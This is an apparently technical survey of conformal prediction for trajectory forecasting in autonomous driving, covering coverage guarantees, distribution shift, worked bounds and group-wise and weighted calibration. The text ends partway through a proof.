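# Distribution Shift and Coverage Failure in Calibrated Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving

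## Trajectory prediction sets and the promise of coverage

Trajectory prediction in automated driving forecasts where other road users will be over the next few seconds. A self-driving vehicle (the *ego vehicle*) needs these forecasts to choose a path, because the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around it will move while it drives. The forecasts are often wrong, so one approach is to surround each with a region, called a *prediction set*, sized on past traffic to contain the road user's true position with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Coverage* is the fraction of cases in which the set does contain the true position. Coverage is mathematically guaranteed to reach the target, however poor the forecasts, provided that new traffic resembles the traffic used to size the sets. When the two differ, which is called *distribution shift*, the guarantee no longer holds, and coverage can drop while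 the sets look the same as before.

### What a predictor takes in and puts out

A *trajectory predictor* is a model, today nearly always a neural network, that forecasts a road user's future positions from recent motion and, usually, a map. The motion data cover a second or more of tracked positions, headings and speeds for every road user in the scene. The survey *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats maps, road geometry, traffic signals and static obstacles as optional inputs, so two predictors can use quite different amounts of information about the same junction. The output is a position at each of a series of time steps, typically covering the next 3 to 8 seconds.

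Most predictors output several possible paths, or *modes*, each with a confidence score, as *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (2025) describes. They do this because a road user's intent is unknown and past motion may not reveal it, as *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization* (2026) explains. A car that approaches a junction without indicating may go straight on or turn right, and hardly any driver would take the average of those two paths.

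Researchers train and test predictors mostly on public recordings. Four datasets come up repeatedly:

- nuScenes holds 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore. Its prediction task covers 6 seconds at two positions a second, which makes 12 steps.
- Argoverse 2 holds 250,000 scenarios of 11 seconds from six US cities, with 6 seconds to predict at ten positions a second.
- Waymo Open Motion holds more than 100,000 segments of 20 seconds, also from US cities, and its task reaches 8 seconds ahead.
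- nuPlan, which its makers built for testing planners, holds over 1,300 hours of driving, according to *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025).

The planner, the software that chooses the ego vehicle's path, needs more than a best guess because it must allow for prediction error. Suppose the vehicle must stay 2 metres from a pedestrian. A plan that keeps 2 metres from the predicted position leaves only 1 metre if the pedestrian is a metre closer than predicted. If the planner instead draws a disc of radius *r* around the prediction and keeps 2 + *r* metres from its centre, the true gap is at least 2 metres whenever the pedestrian is inside the disc. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) uses this step to turn the coverage of the discs into a guarantee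 on the probability of keeping the distance. Very large discs may leave the vehicle no path between them, so a good set reaches its target coverage and is also small.

### Split conformal prediction

The standard way to size the disc is *split conformal prediction*, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) presents in a general form. For one road user and one future moment, say 3 seconds ahead, the method works as follows.

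1. Choose a *score* (in full, a nonconformity score), a number that measures how wrong a prediction was. The simplest is the distance in metres between the predicted and the true position.
2. Take *n* recorded cases that played no part in training the predictor. These form the *calibration set*. Run the predictor on each one and compute its score.
3. Sort the *n* scores from smallest to largest.
4. Pick the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where 1 − α is the target coverage and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score *q*.
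5. For a new case, draw the region of all positions whose score would be at most *q*. With the distance score, that is a disc of radius *q* around the predicted position.

With *n* = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the formula gives 1,001 × 0.9 = 900.9, which rounds up to 901. If the 901st smallest error is 2.4 metres, every new prediction gets a disc of radius 2.4 metres. Step 2 requires fresh cases because a network's errors on its own training data are usually too small. A 90% target also requires at least nine cases. With eight, the formula selects the ninth smallest error, which does not exist, so the region becomes the whole plane.

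The procedure works with any score, but Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in practice. For example, dividing the distance by the model's uncertainty estimate gives larger discs where that estimate is high and smaller ones where it is low, with the same guarantee.

The proof uses ranks. Let *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and let *s* be the score of the new case. The true position lies inside the region exactly when *s* ≤ *q*. Adding *s* to the *n* calibration scores makes a list of *n* + 1. Leaving ties aside, *s* ≤ *q* exactly when *s* is among the *k* smallest scores on the longer list, because a score above *q* leaves the *k* smallest unchanged and a score below *q* becomes one of them.

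Only the next step involves an assumption about traffic. If the calibration cases and the new case are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability, then *s* is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to *n* + 1. Its chance of being among the first *k* is therefore *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − α. In the example it is 901/1,001, just over 90%. Ties can only raise this probability. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* that for scores with a continuous distribution, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(*n* + 1), here a tenth of a percentage point.

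The argument holds even if the predictor is poor. Large errors on the calibration set make *q* large, so the discs are still valid but too big to be useful. The argument does require exchangeability, which holds when recordings are randomly split between the calibration and test sets. If the calibration cases come from dry afternoons and the new one from a snowstorm, *s* will tend to be among the largest errors, and its chance of being among the 901 smallest will no longer be 901/1,001.

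*Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (2025) points out that the exchangeability assumption applies to whole trajectories, and that positions within a trajectory may be correlated to any degree. Successive positions of the same car are not exchangeable, since each depends on the one before, so a case has to be a complete recorded path.

### From one time step to a whole path

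A 90% disc at 3 seconds gives no guarantee about the position at 2 or 4 seconds. A planner must avoid collisions at every moment, so it needs *simultaneous coverage*, which means that the whole future path stays inside its regions and a single step outside counts as a miss. If a forecast had 12 steps, each with its own 90% disc, and misses at different steps were independent, the whole path would stay inside only 0.9¹² = 28% of the time. Real misses tend to occur together, so the true figure would be higher, but it can't be determined from the single-step guarantees alone.

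The oldest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which splits the permitted error over the steps. For a 90% target and 12 steps, each disc must have coverage of 1 − 0.1/12, or 99.17%. The chance of at least one miss cannot exceed the sum of the 12 separate chances, which is 0.1. The planner of Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues uses this correction to get its guarantee. However, the correction makes the radius at each step depend on the few largest errors in the calibration set. With 1,000 calibration cases, the radius is the 993rd smallest error, and with fewer than 119 cases there is no finite radius. With 60 steps, as in Argoverse 2, the radius is the largest of the 1,000 errors.

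The Bonferroni correction would be only slightly conservative if misses at the 12 time steps were independent, since joint coverage would be 0.9917¹², or about 90.4%, against a target of 90%. It is more conservative than that because misses cluster. When a driver turns off a road that the predictor expected them to follow, the car is outside its disc at every later step, and the correction counts that one mistake again at each of them.

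Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, avoid the sum by giving the whole path one score. They multiply the error at each step *t* by a weight *w*ₜ and take the largest result:

score = max(*w*₁ × error₁, …, *w*_T × error_T)

One run of split conformal prediction on this score gives a threshold *C*, and the disc at step *t* has radius *C*/*w*ₜ. The path stays inside all its discs exactly when its score is at most *C*, so the coverage guarantee for the score also holds for all steps at once. Because errors grow with time, equal weights would let the last step's error dominate the score, and the first disc would be as large as the last. Cleaveland and colleagues choose the weights by optimisation on a separate part of the calibration data. Weights fitted to the same cases that set *C* would suit those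 cases better than a new case, and the scores would no longer be exchangeable.

They tested the method on simulated pedestrians, with 20 steps over 2.5 seconds and a 95% target. Over 100 random splits of the data, their discs covered the whole path in an average of 95.6% of cases, compared with 99.5% for Bonferroni. They fitted the weights on only 50 trajectories, so the method need not require much extra data.

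The *copula* method models the clustering directly. A copula is a function that describes how several quantities vary together, separately from how each varies alone. *Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Sun and Yu, 2022) splits the calibration set in two. The first part gives the distribution of errors at each step, which converts any error in metres to a percentile. The second part shows how often a path's errors stay below a given list of percentiles, one per step, at all steps at once. An optimiser then searches for a list with a low total that holds for at least 90% of paths, and the first part's distributions convert those percentiles back to metres. Bonferroni amounts to setting every percentile at 1 − α/T, regardless of how errors vary together.

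Sun and Yu compared the Bonferroni and copula methods on real traffic from the first version of Argoverse, predicting 3 seconds ahead with a 90% coverage target. Bonferroni covered 98.8% of paths. The copula method covered 90.2%, with regions that were 68% smaller according to the paper's table, or 40% according to its text. The copula method needs more data because both parts of the calibration set must be large enough. In a test on COVID-19 case counts with only 100 calibration series, it missed the target in one trial in three.

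### Sets for predictors with several modes

A single disc suits a predictor that outputs a single path. At a junction, the disc has to be wide enough to span both the road ahead and the turning, so much of the area it covers is pavement. The usual fix is to change the score again, this time to the distance from the true position to the *nearest* of the positions predicted by the *K* modes. The set of positions with a score of at most *q* is then a union of *K* discs, one around each mode, which merge as *q* grows. The rank argument still applies without changes.

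For whole paths, the order in which the score takes the maximum and minimum matters. If it takes the largest scaled error along each mode, then the smallest of those *K* values, the prediction set is a group of tubes, and the true path is covered only if it stays in one tube throughout. Choosing the nearest mode separately at each step gives a weaker guarantee, because a path that starts in the right-turn tube and ends in the straight-on tube still counts as covered.

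A union of equal discs also ignores the confidence scores, so a path with 2% probability gets as much space as one with 70%. Scores based on the predicted probability density take these probabilities into account, but the resulting regions can have any shape. Tumu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) argue in *Multi-Modal Conformal Prediction Regions with Simple Structures by Optimizing Convex Shape Templates* that planners cannot handle such shapes efficiently. They instead take a predictor that outputs a single path, group its past errors into clusters, fit a simple shape such as an ellipse or a rectangle to each cluster, and calibrate the shapes together on fresh data. In their vehicle example, the regions were up to 68% smaller than a circle at the same 90% coverage.

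In *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction*, Lützow, Garatti and colleagues (2026) reused that benchmark, a vehicle at an intersection, and found that the benefit of extra shapes depended on how the errors were distributed. Three seconds ahead, the errors fell into three clusters, and a union of three ellipses had an average area of 2.79, compared with 6.82 for a single ellipse produced with the same kind of data split. At 0.2 seconds ahead, there was only one cluster, and fitting three ellipses to it occasionally produced enormous regions.

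Without calibration, a region to which the network assigns 90% probability may not contain the true path 90% of the time, because nothing in training forces the network's probabilities to match frequencies on the road. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) makes this point about its own model and therefore adds a conformal correction at each time step. In a test on Argoverse, Sun and Yu trained a network with dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network and estimates uncertainty from the spread of its answers. Its nominal 90% regions contained the true path only 27.9% of the time, on data with no deliberate shift. The network was plainer than the predictor used for the conformal sets, so the result is a poor guide to how accurate dropout models can be.

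### Marginal and conditional coverage

Conformal prediction guarantees *marginal coverage*, which means coverage averaged over all cases and over all calibration sets that might have been drawn. Coverage can therefore be lower than the guaranteed level for some kinds of cases, or for the particular calibration set used.

True coverage varies with the calibration set drawn. For independent cases and continuous scores, it follows a beta distribution. With 1,000 cases and a 90% target, its standard deviation is just under one percentage point, so most calibration sets give between 88% and 92% coverage. A developer who has only one set may prefer a stricter guarantee, that coverage reaches 90% for all but a small fraction of possible calibration sets. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call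 this a two-level guarantee. The simplest version sets *q* at a higher percentile of the scores. For 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, it uses the 94th percentile instead of the 90th.

The average over cases matters more for driving. Suppose 80% of the calibration cases are cars going straight, with coverage of 95%, and 20% are cars turning, with coverage of 70%. Overall coverage is 90%, so the guarantee holds, yet 30% of the turning cars leave their regions. Coverage within a given kind of case is called *conditional coverage*, and split conformal prediction does not guarantee it.

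No method can guarantee coverage for every possible input without further assumptions, as Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues note in their survey. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so no traffic situation recurs exactly, and the calibration set contains no other examples of the same situation. Coverage can be guaranteed for a few broad categories, however. For example, calibrating on left turns alone can guarantee coverage for left turns as a group, but this approach leaves fewer cases for setting each threshold and requires the categories to be defined in advance.

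### Three ways in which traffic can differ

The turning cars also show how average coverage can fail after deployment. If the vehicle moves to a district where half the cars turn, coverage falls below 90% even though no driver behaves differently. This is *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of the situation *X* changes but the distribution of the subsequent path *Y* given *X* does not. Here *X* is everything the predictor receives as input.

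Behaviour can also change. At junctions with the same layout and the same speeds, drivers in one city may pull out into gaps that drivers in another would leave. Statisticians often call this *concept shift*. It is harder to correct because recordings from the old city do not contain the new behaviour, and reweighting them cannot add it.

Whether a change counts as covariate shift depends on the predictor's inputs. Rain, for example, lengthens braking distances. If the inputs include the weather, a wet month changes the mix of situations, but if they consist of positions and a map, vehicles appear to behave differently in identical situations. The same problem arises with traffic lights when the inputs omit their state. A method that assumes covariate shift may therefore be sound for one predictor and unsound for another on the same street.

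The remaining kind, *policy-induced shift*, occurs because other road users react to how the ego vehicle drives, so a change in its driving changes the paths it has to predict. For example, edging into a merge makes other drivers brake, while hanging back encourages them to close the gap. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues exclude this shift by assuming, in their planner's guarantee, that the vehicle's actions do not change the distribution of anyone else's trajectory. They consider this approximately true when a car drives conservatively enough that pedestrians carry on as usual.

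The assumption is hardest to defend in dense traffic, where getting through depends on others giving way. A recording captures how other drivers reacted to the recording vehicle, as its driver or software handled it that day. Prediction sets also create a feedback loop because the planner uses them to decide how to drive. Larger sets make the vehicle more hesitant, and other drivers respond to that hesitation. The errors used to size the sets therefore come from traffic that was reacting to a vehicle that drove differently.

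## Theory: why coverage falls when traffic changes, and by how much

A new city, a change in driving habits and the ego vehicle's own behaviour all affect coverage by the same route. After calibration the threshold *q* is a fixed number, 2.4 metres in the earlier example, and the vehicle keeps using it whatever the traffic does. Let *F*(*r*) be the probability that a score in calibration traffic is at most *r*, and let *G*(*r*) be the same probability in the new traffic. The true position lies inside the prediction set exactly when its score is at most *q*, so

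coverage in calibration traffic = *F*(*q*)

coverage in new traffic = *G*(*q*)

and the change in coverage is *G*(*q*) − *F*(*q*). Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the first line in a proof about calibration sets. The second follows in the same way, provided that the new case is independent of the calibration data. If the score sums up a whole path, the same two lines give simultaneous coverage.

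A shift therefore changes coverage only if it changes the share of scores above *q*. Suppose more cars drive east in the new district and fewer drive north. The inputs change, but a predictor that describes each path relative to the car's own heading makes the same errors, and coverage stays at 90%. Coverage also stays the same if the typical error rises from 0.5 to 1 metre but the share of errors above 2.4 metres does not change. Long and colleagues accordingly state the problem of distribution shift entirely in terms of scores, as finding the smallest threshold that a score from the new distribution will stay below with the target probability.

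The choice of score also determines which shifts reduce coverage. For example, some scores divide the error by the network's own uncertainty estimate. When rain doubles the errors, such a score stays the same if the estimate also doubles, but it doubles if the estimate doesn't change.

Coverage can also rise when traffic changes. Cars in a traffic jam move little in three seconds, so prediction errors tend to be small, and a disc calibrated on free-flowing traffic will be larger than necessary. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) points out that the direction of the change can't be known in advance without further assumptions. Coverage tends to fall as outcomes become more variable, and vice versa.

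They also isolated the effect in an experiment on electricity transfers between two Australian states, recorded over two and a half years. They used a form of conformal prediction that refits its model as new data arrive. With a 90% target, coverage was 85.2% when the data came in their true order and 89.9% when they shuffled the same data at random. Most of the shortfall came in the middle of the period, when the transfers were noisier, and coverage then recovered by itself.

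### A changed mix, and larger errors

The turning cars from the previous section give the simplest calculation. One threshold covers 95% of cars going straight and 70% of cars turning. If π is the share of cars that turn, then

coverage = 0.95 × (1 − π) + 0.70 × π = 0.95 − 0.25π

With 20% turning, coverage is 0.76 + 0.14 = 90%. In a district where half the cars turn, it is 0.475 + 0.35 = 82.5%, so the miss rate rises from 10% to 17.5%. The loss of 7.5 points is the change in the share of turns, 0.3, multiplied by the difference in coverage between the two groups, 0.25. Coverage therefore stays the same if the share of turns doesn't change or if both groups have equal coverage. In this example, coverage is lowest, at 70%, when every car turns.

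Larger errors have no such floor. Suppose that the prediction error along the road and the error across it are independent, and that both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The distance between predicted and true position then follows a *Rayleigh distribution*:

*F*(*r*) = 1 − exp(−*r*²/2σ²)

For 90% coverage, exp(−*q*²/2σ²) must equal 0.1, which gives *q* = σ√(2 ln 10), or about 2.15σ. Now let all errors grow by a factor *c*, so that σ becomes *c*σ while *q* stays the same. The exponent shrinks by a factor of *c*², and

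*G*(*q*) = 1 − exp(−*q*²/2*c*²σ²) = 1 − 0.1^(1/*c*²)

If errors grow by half, 1/*c*² is 0.444, so the miss rate is 0.1^0.444 = 0.359 and coverage is about 64%. If errors double, 1/*c*² is 0.25, so the miss rate is 0.1^0.25 = 0.562 and coverage is about 44%. The other columns of this table are calculated the same way, with other permitted miss rates α in place of 0.1.

| Errors multiplied by | 90% target | 95% target | 99% target |
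|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 97.3% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 1.1 | 85.1% | 91.6% | 97.8% |
| 1.5 | 64.1% | 73.6% | 87.1% |
| 2 | 43.8% | 52.7% | 68.4% |

With a stricter target, coverage falls by fewer percentage points, but the miss rate grows by a larger factor. When errors grow by half, misses become 3.6 times as frequent for the 90% set and 13 times as frequent for the 99% set. For a planner that relies on misses being rare, that factor may matter more than the drop in percentage points.

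These numbers depend on the Rayleigh shape, which has few very large errors. With an exponential distribution, which has a longer tail, coverage would be 1 − 0.1^(1/*c*), and doubling the errors would reduce the coverage of a 90% set to 68% instead of 44%. The longer tail puts *q* far above the typical error, so a typical error can double and still fall inside the disc. Calculating the loss of coverage from a growth in average error therefore also requires knowing the shape of the error distribution near *q*.

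### A bound on the loss

Calculating *G*(*q*) requires recordings from the new traffic, and there may be none before deployment. A developer who can put an upper bound on the difference between the old and new score distributions can still bound the loss of coverage. The usual measure of this difference is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. Because *F*(*q*) and *G*(*q*) are the probabilities that the old and new distributions assign to a score of at most *q*, *G*(*q*) can fall below *F*(*q*) by no more than the distance *d* between them. *F*(*q*) averages at least 1 − α over calibration sets, so coverage in the new traffic averages at least 1 − α − *d*.

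That short argument assumes that the calibration cases are independent draws from a single distribution. Barber and colleagues proved a bound that holds no matter how the cases are distributed or related.

1. Put the *n* calibration scores and the new score on one list, with the new score last. Call a score *strange* if it is among the largest α(*n* + 1), rounded down. The prediction set misses exactly when the new score is strange.
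2. At most a fraction α of the positions on the list hold strange scores, so a position picked at random holds one with probability at most α.
3. Swap the new score with the *i*-th calibration score. The swap does not affect the ranking, so the new score, now in position *i*, is strange exactly when it was strange before.
4. The probability that position *i* holds a strange score can differ between the original and the swapped list by at most *dᵢ*, the total variation distance between the two lists.
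5. Average over all the positions. The probability of a miss is at most α plus the average of the distances.

Coverage is at least 1 − α − (*d*₁ + … + *dₙ*)/(*n* + 1). If the data are exchangeable, a swap does not change their joint distribution, so every *dᵢ* is zero and the bound reduces to the ordinary guarantee. If the cases are independent, *dᵢ* is at most 2*d* − *d*², where *d* is the distance between the distributions of the *i*-th score and the new score.

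The bound is most useful when only some of the calibration cases match the new traffic. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 independent cases match it, and the other 100 come from an old sensor whose scores don't overlap at all with those from the new traffic. Only those 100 cases contribute to the bound, and each adds at most 1/1,001, so coverage can fall by at most 100/1,001, or about ten percentage points.

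When the whole calibration set differs from the new traffic, the bound is much weaker. The next table compares both bounds with the true coverage in the worked examples, which all have a 90% target. For the changed mix, *d* is the change in the share of turns. This equals the distance between the two traffic distributions, so it is an upper limit on the distance between the score distributions.

| Shift | *d* | Direct bound, 0.9 − *d* | Swap bound | True coverage |
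|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns rise from 20% to 50% | 0.30 | 60% | 39% | 82.5% |
| Errors grow by half | 0.29 | 61% | 40% | 64% |
| Errors double | 0.47 | 43% | 18% | 44% |

The direct bound is nearly exact when errors grow, because the two score distributions differ most near *q*. It is far too pessimistic when the mix changes, because all the additional turning cars count towards *d*, even though most of them stay inside their discs.

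Measuring the distance on raw data makes the bound much looser. A predictor's input includes a map and the tracks of everyone nearby, and no junction in a new city has exactly the same map as one in the old city. The two sets of inputs never overlap, so *d* is 1 and the bound allows coverage of zero, even if the errors are the same in both places. Barber and colleagues stress that their bound needs only the distances between lists of scores. In their regression example, those distances shrink towards zero as data accumulate, while the distances between lists of raw data do not.

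Total variation can exaggerate the loss of coverage even when it compares scores. Suppose that new software rounds every score to a whole centimetre. A continuous score is almost never a whole number of centimetres, so the distance is again 1, though coverage hardly changes. Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, derive bounds from a variant of the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance*, the largest vertical gap between the curves *F* and *G*. Their variant never exceeds the total variation distance, and in the rounding example it is tiny. They still doubt the practical value of such corrections for conformal prediction, because the correction becomes negligible only if the distance goes to zero. Collecting more recordings from the old city does not reduce its distance from the new one.

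The bounds also subtract the same amount from every coverage target. With a 99% target and a distance of 0.05, the direct bound permits a miss rate of 6%, six times the intended 1%. The bounds do not determine whether coverage rises or falls, since Barber and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, coverage can exceed the target by at most the same average distance plus 1/(*n* + 1).

A shift that is easy to detect may reduce coverage only slightly. Barber and colleagues describe a sequence of yes-or-no outcomes in which "yes" is slightly more likely than "no" at even positions and slightly less likely at odd ones. The alternation is unmistakable in a long enough record, but if the probabilities of "yes" are 50.5% and 49.5%, coverage falls by at most two percentage points.

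### No useful guarantee for every situation

In the example of the turning cars, coverage fell because the two groups had unequal coverage. If both had 90% coverage, any mix of them would too. More generally, Angelopoulos and colleagues note that coverage of at least 90% in every individual situation implies the same under every covariate shift, because an average of numbers that are all at least 90% is at least 90% whatever the weights. But Vladimir Vovk, a founder of conformal prediction, concluded in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) that precise coverage for each individual object is usually not achievable. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) restate the result in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*: if situations vary continuously, any method that guarantees such coverage for all distributions must produce prediction sets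 of infinite expected size.

The proof in Angelopoulos and colleagues' textbook starts with one exact traffic situation *x* and any position *y*, even an absurd one such as a rooftop. It compares the real world with a second world that is identical except that, once in a billion cases, *x* occurs and the car ends up at *y*. In the second world *x* practically always leads to *y*, so a method that guarantees 90% coverage in every situation must include *y* in its set for *x* with at least 90% probability. But a calibration set of 1,000 cases from that world has at most a one-in-a-million chance of containing the rare event. Without it, the method can't distinguish the set from real-world data, so it must also include *y* in the real world with essentially the same probability. Making the event rarer still removes the remaining difference. The argument works for any *y*, so the same is true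 of every position on the map.

A method that outputs the entire plane 90% of the time and an empty set the other 10% would satisfy the guarantee, and the theorem shows that no method can do meaningfully better. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimates of the mean or median outcome in a given situation.

The theorem applies only to guarantees that need no assumptions. It does not rule out a predictor whose coverage happens to be close to 90% in nearly all real situations. It also does not apply if one assumes that behaviour changes smoothly from one situation to the next, because cases close to *x* can then stand in for *x*, and coverage in each situation can approach the target as the data grow. This assumption seems reasonable for a car's speed on an open road, but less so near a stop line, where half a metre or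 half a second can separate a driver who brakes from one who carries on.

A weaker goal is 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of traffic, however the group is defined. A crude method achieves this by setting the overall target at 99.5%, so that misses make up at most 0.5% of all cases. Even if every miss fell in a single group with a 5% share, only one in ten of that group's cases would be a miss. However, the method needs larger prediction sets. With Rayleigh errors, the 99.5% disc has 2.3 times the area of the 90% disc. Barber and colleagues proved, for outcomes that are a single number, such as a position along a lane, that no method can guarantee this coverage with sets much smaller on average than the crude method needs. This is because the guarantee must hold for all possible groups, including those that someone could pick out only after seeing where the misses fell.

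### Calibrating by group

*Group-wise calibration*, which runs split conformal prediction separately in each of a few predefined groups, gives a practical guarantee. With 800 calibration cases of cars going straight and 200 of cars turning, the threshold is the 721st smallest score for the straight group and the 181st smallest for the turning group. Exchangeable cases remain exchangeable within a group, so the rank argument applies to each group separately, and each gets at least 90% coverage on average over calibration sets. If errors in both groups followed Rayleigh distributions, the common 2.4-metre disc would become a 2.1-metre disc for straight driving and a 3.3-metre disc for turns. A change from 20% to 50% turning cars would then leave coverage at 90%.

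Applying a separate threshold to each group requires knowing which group a case belongs to, but whether a car will turn is part of what is being predicted. One solution is to define groups by what is visible at the time, such as the car's lane or its distance from a junction. Another, *Mondrian conformal prediction*, allows groups that depend on the outcome. It tests each candidate position against the threshold for the group the case would belong to if the car ended up there. A point round the corner would count as a turn, so it is included in the prediction set if its score is below the turning threshold, while a point straight ahead has to meet the stricter threshold for straight driving. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this method also gives at least the target coverage in every group.

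Groups can also overlap, as "turning" and "at night" do. Barber and colleagues give each case the largest threshold among the groups it belongs to, leaving out groups with too few calibration cases. They also show that if the family of groups is too rich, the guarantee requires prediction regions as large as the crude method's. How rich the family can be depends on the number of calibration cases and on the family's *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that its groups can split in every possible way.

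Groups of the form "all situations within some distance of this one" have a VC dimension one more than the number of input variables. With 1,000 calibration cases and 2,001 or more variables, a guarantee that holds for all exchangeable data and every such group above a minimum share of situations requires prediction regions as large as the crude method's. A driving predictor can easily have that many variables, since 50 road users with 11 past positions each and four numbers per position make 2,200. To get smaller regions, the developer would have to define similarity by a handful of features, such as speed and distance to the junction.

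Group-wise calibration protects only against changes in how common each group is. If the turns in the new city are sharper, or if its drivers cut corners, the scores change within the turning group and the guarantee for that group fails in the way described above. Finer groups leave less room for such changes, but each group then has fewer calibration cases. Methods that correct the threshold for a particular shift, instead of preparing for any mix of fixed groups, require more information about the new traffic.

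### Luck in the calibration draw

Even without a shift, coverage varies from one calibration draw to the next, following a beta distribution. The coverage identity gives true coverage as *F*(*q*), where *q* is the *k*-th smallest of the *n* calibration scores. If the scores are continuous and the cases independent, applying *F* to the scores turns them into independent, uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. Coverage is therefore distributed like the *k*-th smallest of *n* such numbers, which has a beta distribution with parameters *k* and *n* + 1 − *k*, regardless of the predictor or the traffic.

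For a 90% target and *n* = 100, *k* is 91 and the standard deviation of coverage is 3.0 percentage points. The middle 95% of calibration sets give coverage between about 84% and 95%, and roughly one set in 18 gives less than 85%. For *n* = 1,000, the standard deviation is 0.9 points, and fewer than one set in 100,000 gives less than 85%. The standard deviation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, so group-wise calibration increases it because each group has fewer examples. Calibrating on the 200 turning cars alone gives a standard deviation of 2.1 points.

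An unlucky calibration set is easy to mistake for a shift because its effect persists. A developer calibrates once and installs the same *q* in every vehicle, so coverage is low in all of them until someone recalibrates. Measuring coverage adds more noise. If the calibration set and the test set have 100 cases each, measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, and the 7.5-point loss from the changed mix is less than two standard deviations. With 1,000 cases in each, the standard deviation is 1.3 points and the same loss is more than five standard deviations. Repeating the calibration with fresh draws from the old traffic also helps separate the two causes, because averaging the results reduces the effect of luck but leaves the loss from the shift.

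### Dependence within a scene

The beta distribution requires independent cases, and Angelopoulos and colleagues caution that exchangeability is not enough. Cases from traffic recordings are often strongly dependent. From a 20-second scene with two positions a second, developers can cut 25 overlapping windows, each with 2 seconds of past and 6 seconds of future. Neighbouring windows share 11 of their 12 future positions, so one unexpected turn produces a run of large errors. Road users in the same scene are also related. If a lorry blocks the lane, everyone behind it brakes or swerves, and the predictor may be wrong about all of them.

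A standard formula from survey statistics approximates the effect. If each scene contributes *m* cases, and ρ is the correlation between misses in the same scene, then *n* cases carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, with 25 cases from each of 40 scenes and an illustrative ρ of 0.2, the 1,000 cases are equivalent to about 172 independent ones, and the standard deviation of coverage is about 2.3 points instead of 0.9.

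Strong dependence can also lower average coverage. In an extreme case, 1,000 cases come from four scenes, and all 250 cases in a scene have the same score. The 901st smallest score is then the largest of four independent values, and the score of a case from a new scene falls below it only 80% of the time on average. A threshold must be computed from at least nine independent values to guarantee 90% coverage.

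A test can hide this if the researcher pools all windows and splits them at random. The two halves are then exchangeable, and coverage comes out near 90%. But most test windows come from the same scenes as windows in the calibration set, whereas a car on the road will meet new scenes. When coverage drops in the next recording campaign, traffic seems to have changed, even though only the scenes are new.

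The safeguard is to split the data by scene, so that no scene contributes to both sides. If scenes are independent draws from the same kind of traffic, taking one random window and one random road user from each restores independence between cases. The guarantee then applies to a randomly chosen road user at a random moment in a new scene. This discards most of the data, since 250 scenes yield only 250 cases, which gives coverage a standard deviation of 1.9 points. A developer who wants every road user in a scene covered at once can instead give each scene a single score, the largest scaled error of anyone in it, but the prediction sets will be larger. Under either method, a vehicle with 90% coverage on average may still go through many scenes without a miss and then meet one in which most of its predictions fail together.

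## Theory: corrections that restore a guarantee, and what each must assume

Two families of methods handle a wider range of shifts than group-wise calibration can. *Reweighting* adjusts how much each calibration case counts, which requires knowing how much more or less common each situation has become. *Budget methods* require only an upper limit on the size of the shift, and they enlarge the prediction sets enough to maintain coverage under any shift within that limit.

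### Reweighting the calibration data

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, introduced *weighted conformal prediction*. It gives each situation *x* a weight

*w*(*x*) = (density of *x* in the new traffic) / (density of *x* in the calibration traffic)

so a situation that is three times as common in the new traffic has a weight of 3. The threshold for a new case then comes from four steps.

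1. Find the weight of each of the *n* calibration cases and of the new case.
2. Divide each weight by the sum of all *n* + 1, so that the resulting shares add up to 1.
3. Attach the new case's share to a score of infinity, because its true score is unknown.
4. Add up the shares, starting with the smallest score, until they reach 1 − α. The score at that point is the threshold *q*.

If all the weights are equal, every share is 1/(*n* + 1) and the method reduces to ordinary split conformal prediction.

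In the earlier example, 800 of the 1,000 calibration cases are cars going straight and 200 are cars turning. Suppose half the cars turn in a new district. Each straight case then gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each turning case gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Both groups now have a total weight of 500, which matches the new mix. If the new case is a turning car, its weight brings the total to 1,002.5, so the threshold is the score at which the running total reaches 90% of that, or 902.25. Weights of 1 and 4 would give the same threshold, because any constant factor cancels in step 2.

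The proof modifies the rank argument for exchangeable cases. Suppose someone mixes the new case with the *n* calibration cases and hides which one is new.

1. The probability that case *i* is the new one is proportional to the density of its situation in the new traffic, multiplied by the densities of all the other situations in the old traffic.
2. The probabilities of the paths, given the situations, are the same whichever case is new, so they cancel. This is where the proof uses the assumption of covariate shift.
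3. Dividing by the old densities of all *n* + 1 situations leaves *w*(*xᵢ*). The probability that case *i* is the new one is therefore its share of the total weight.
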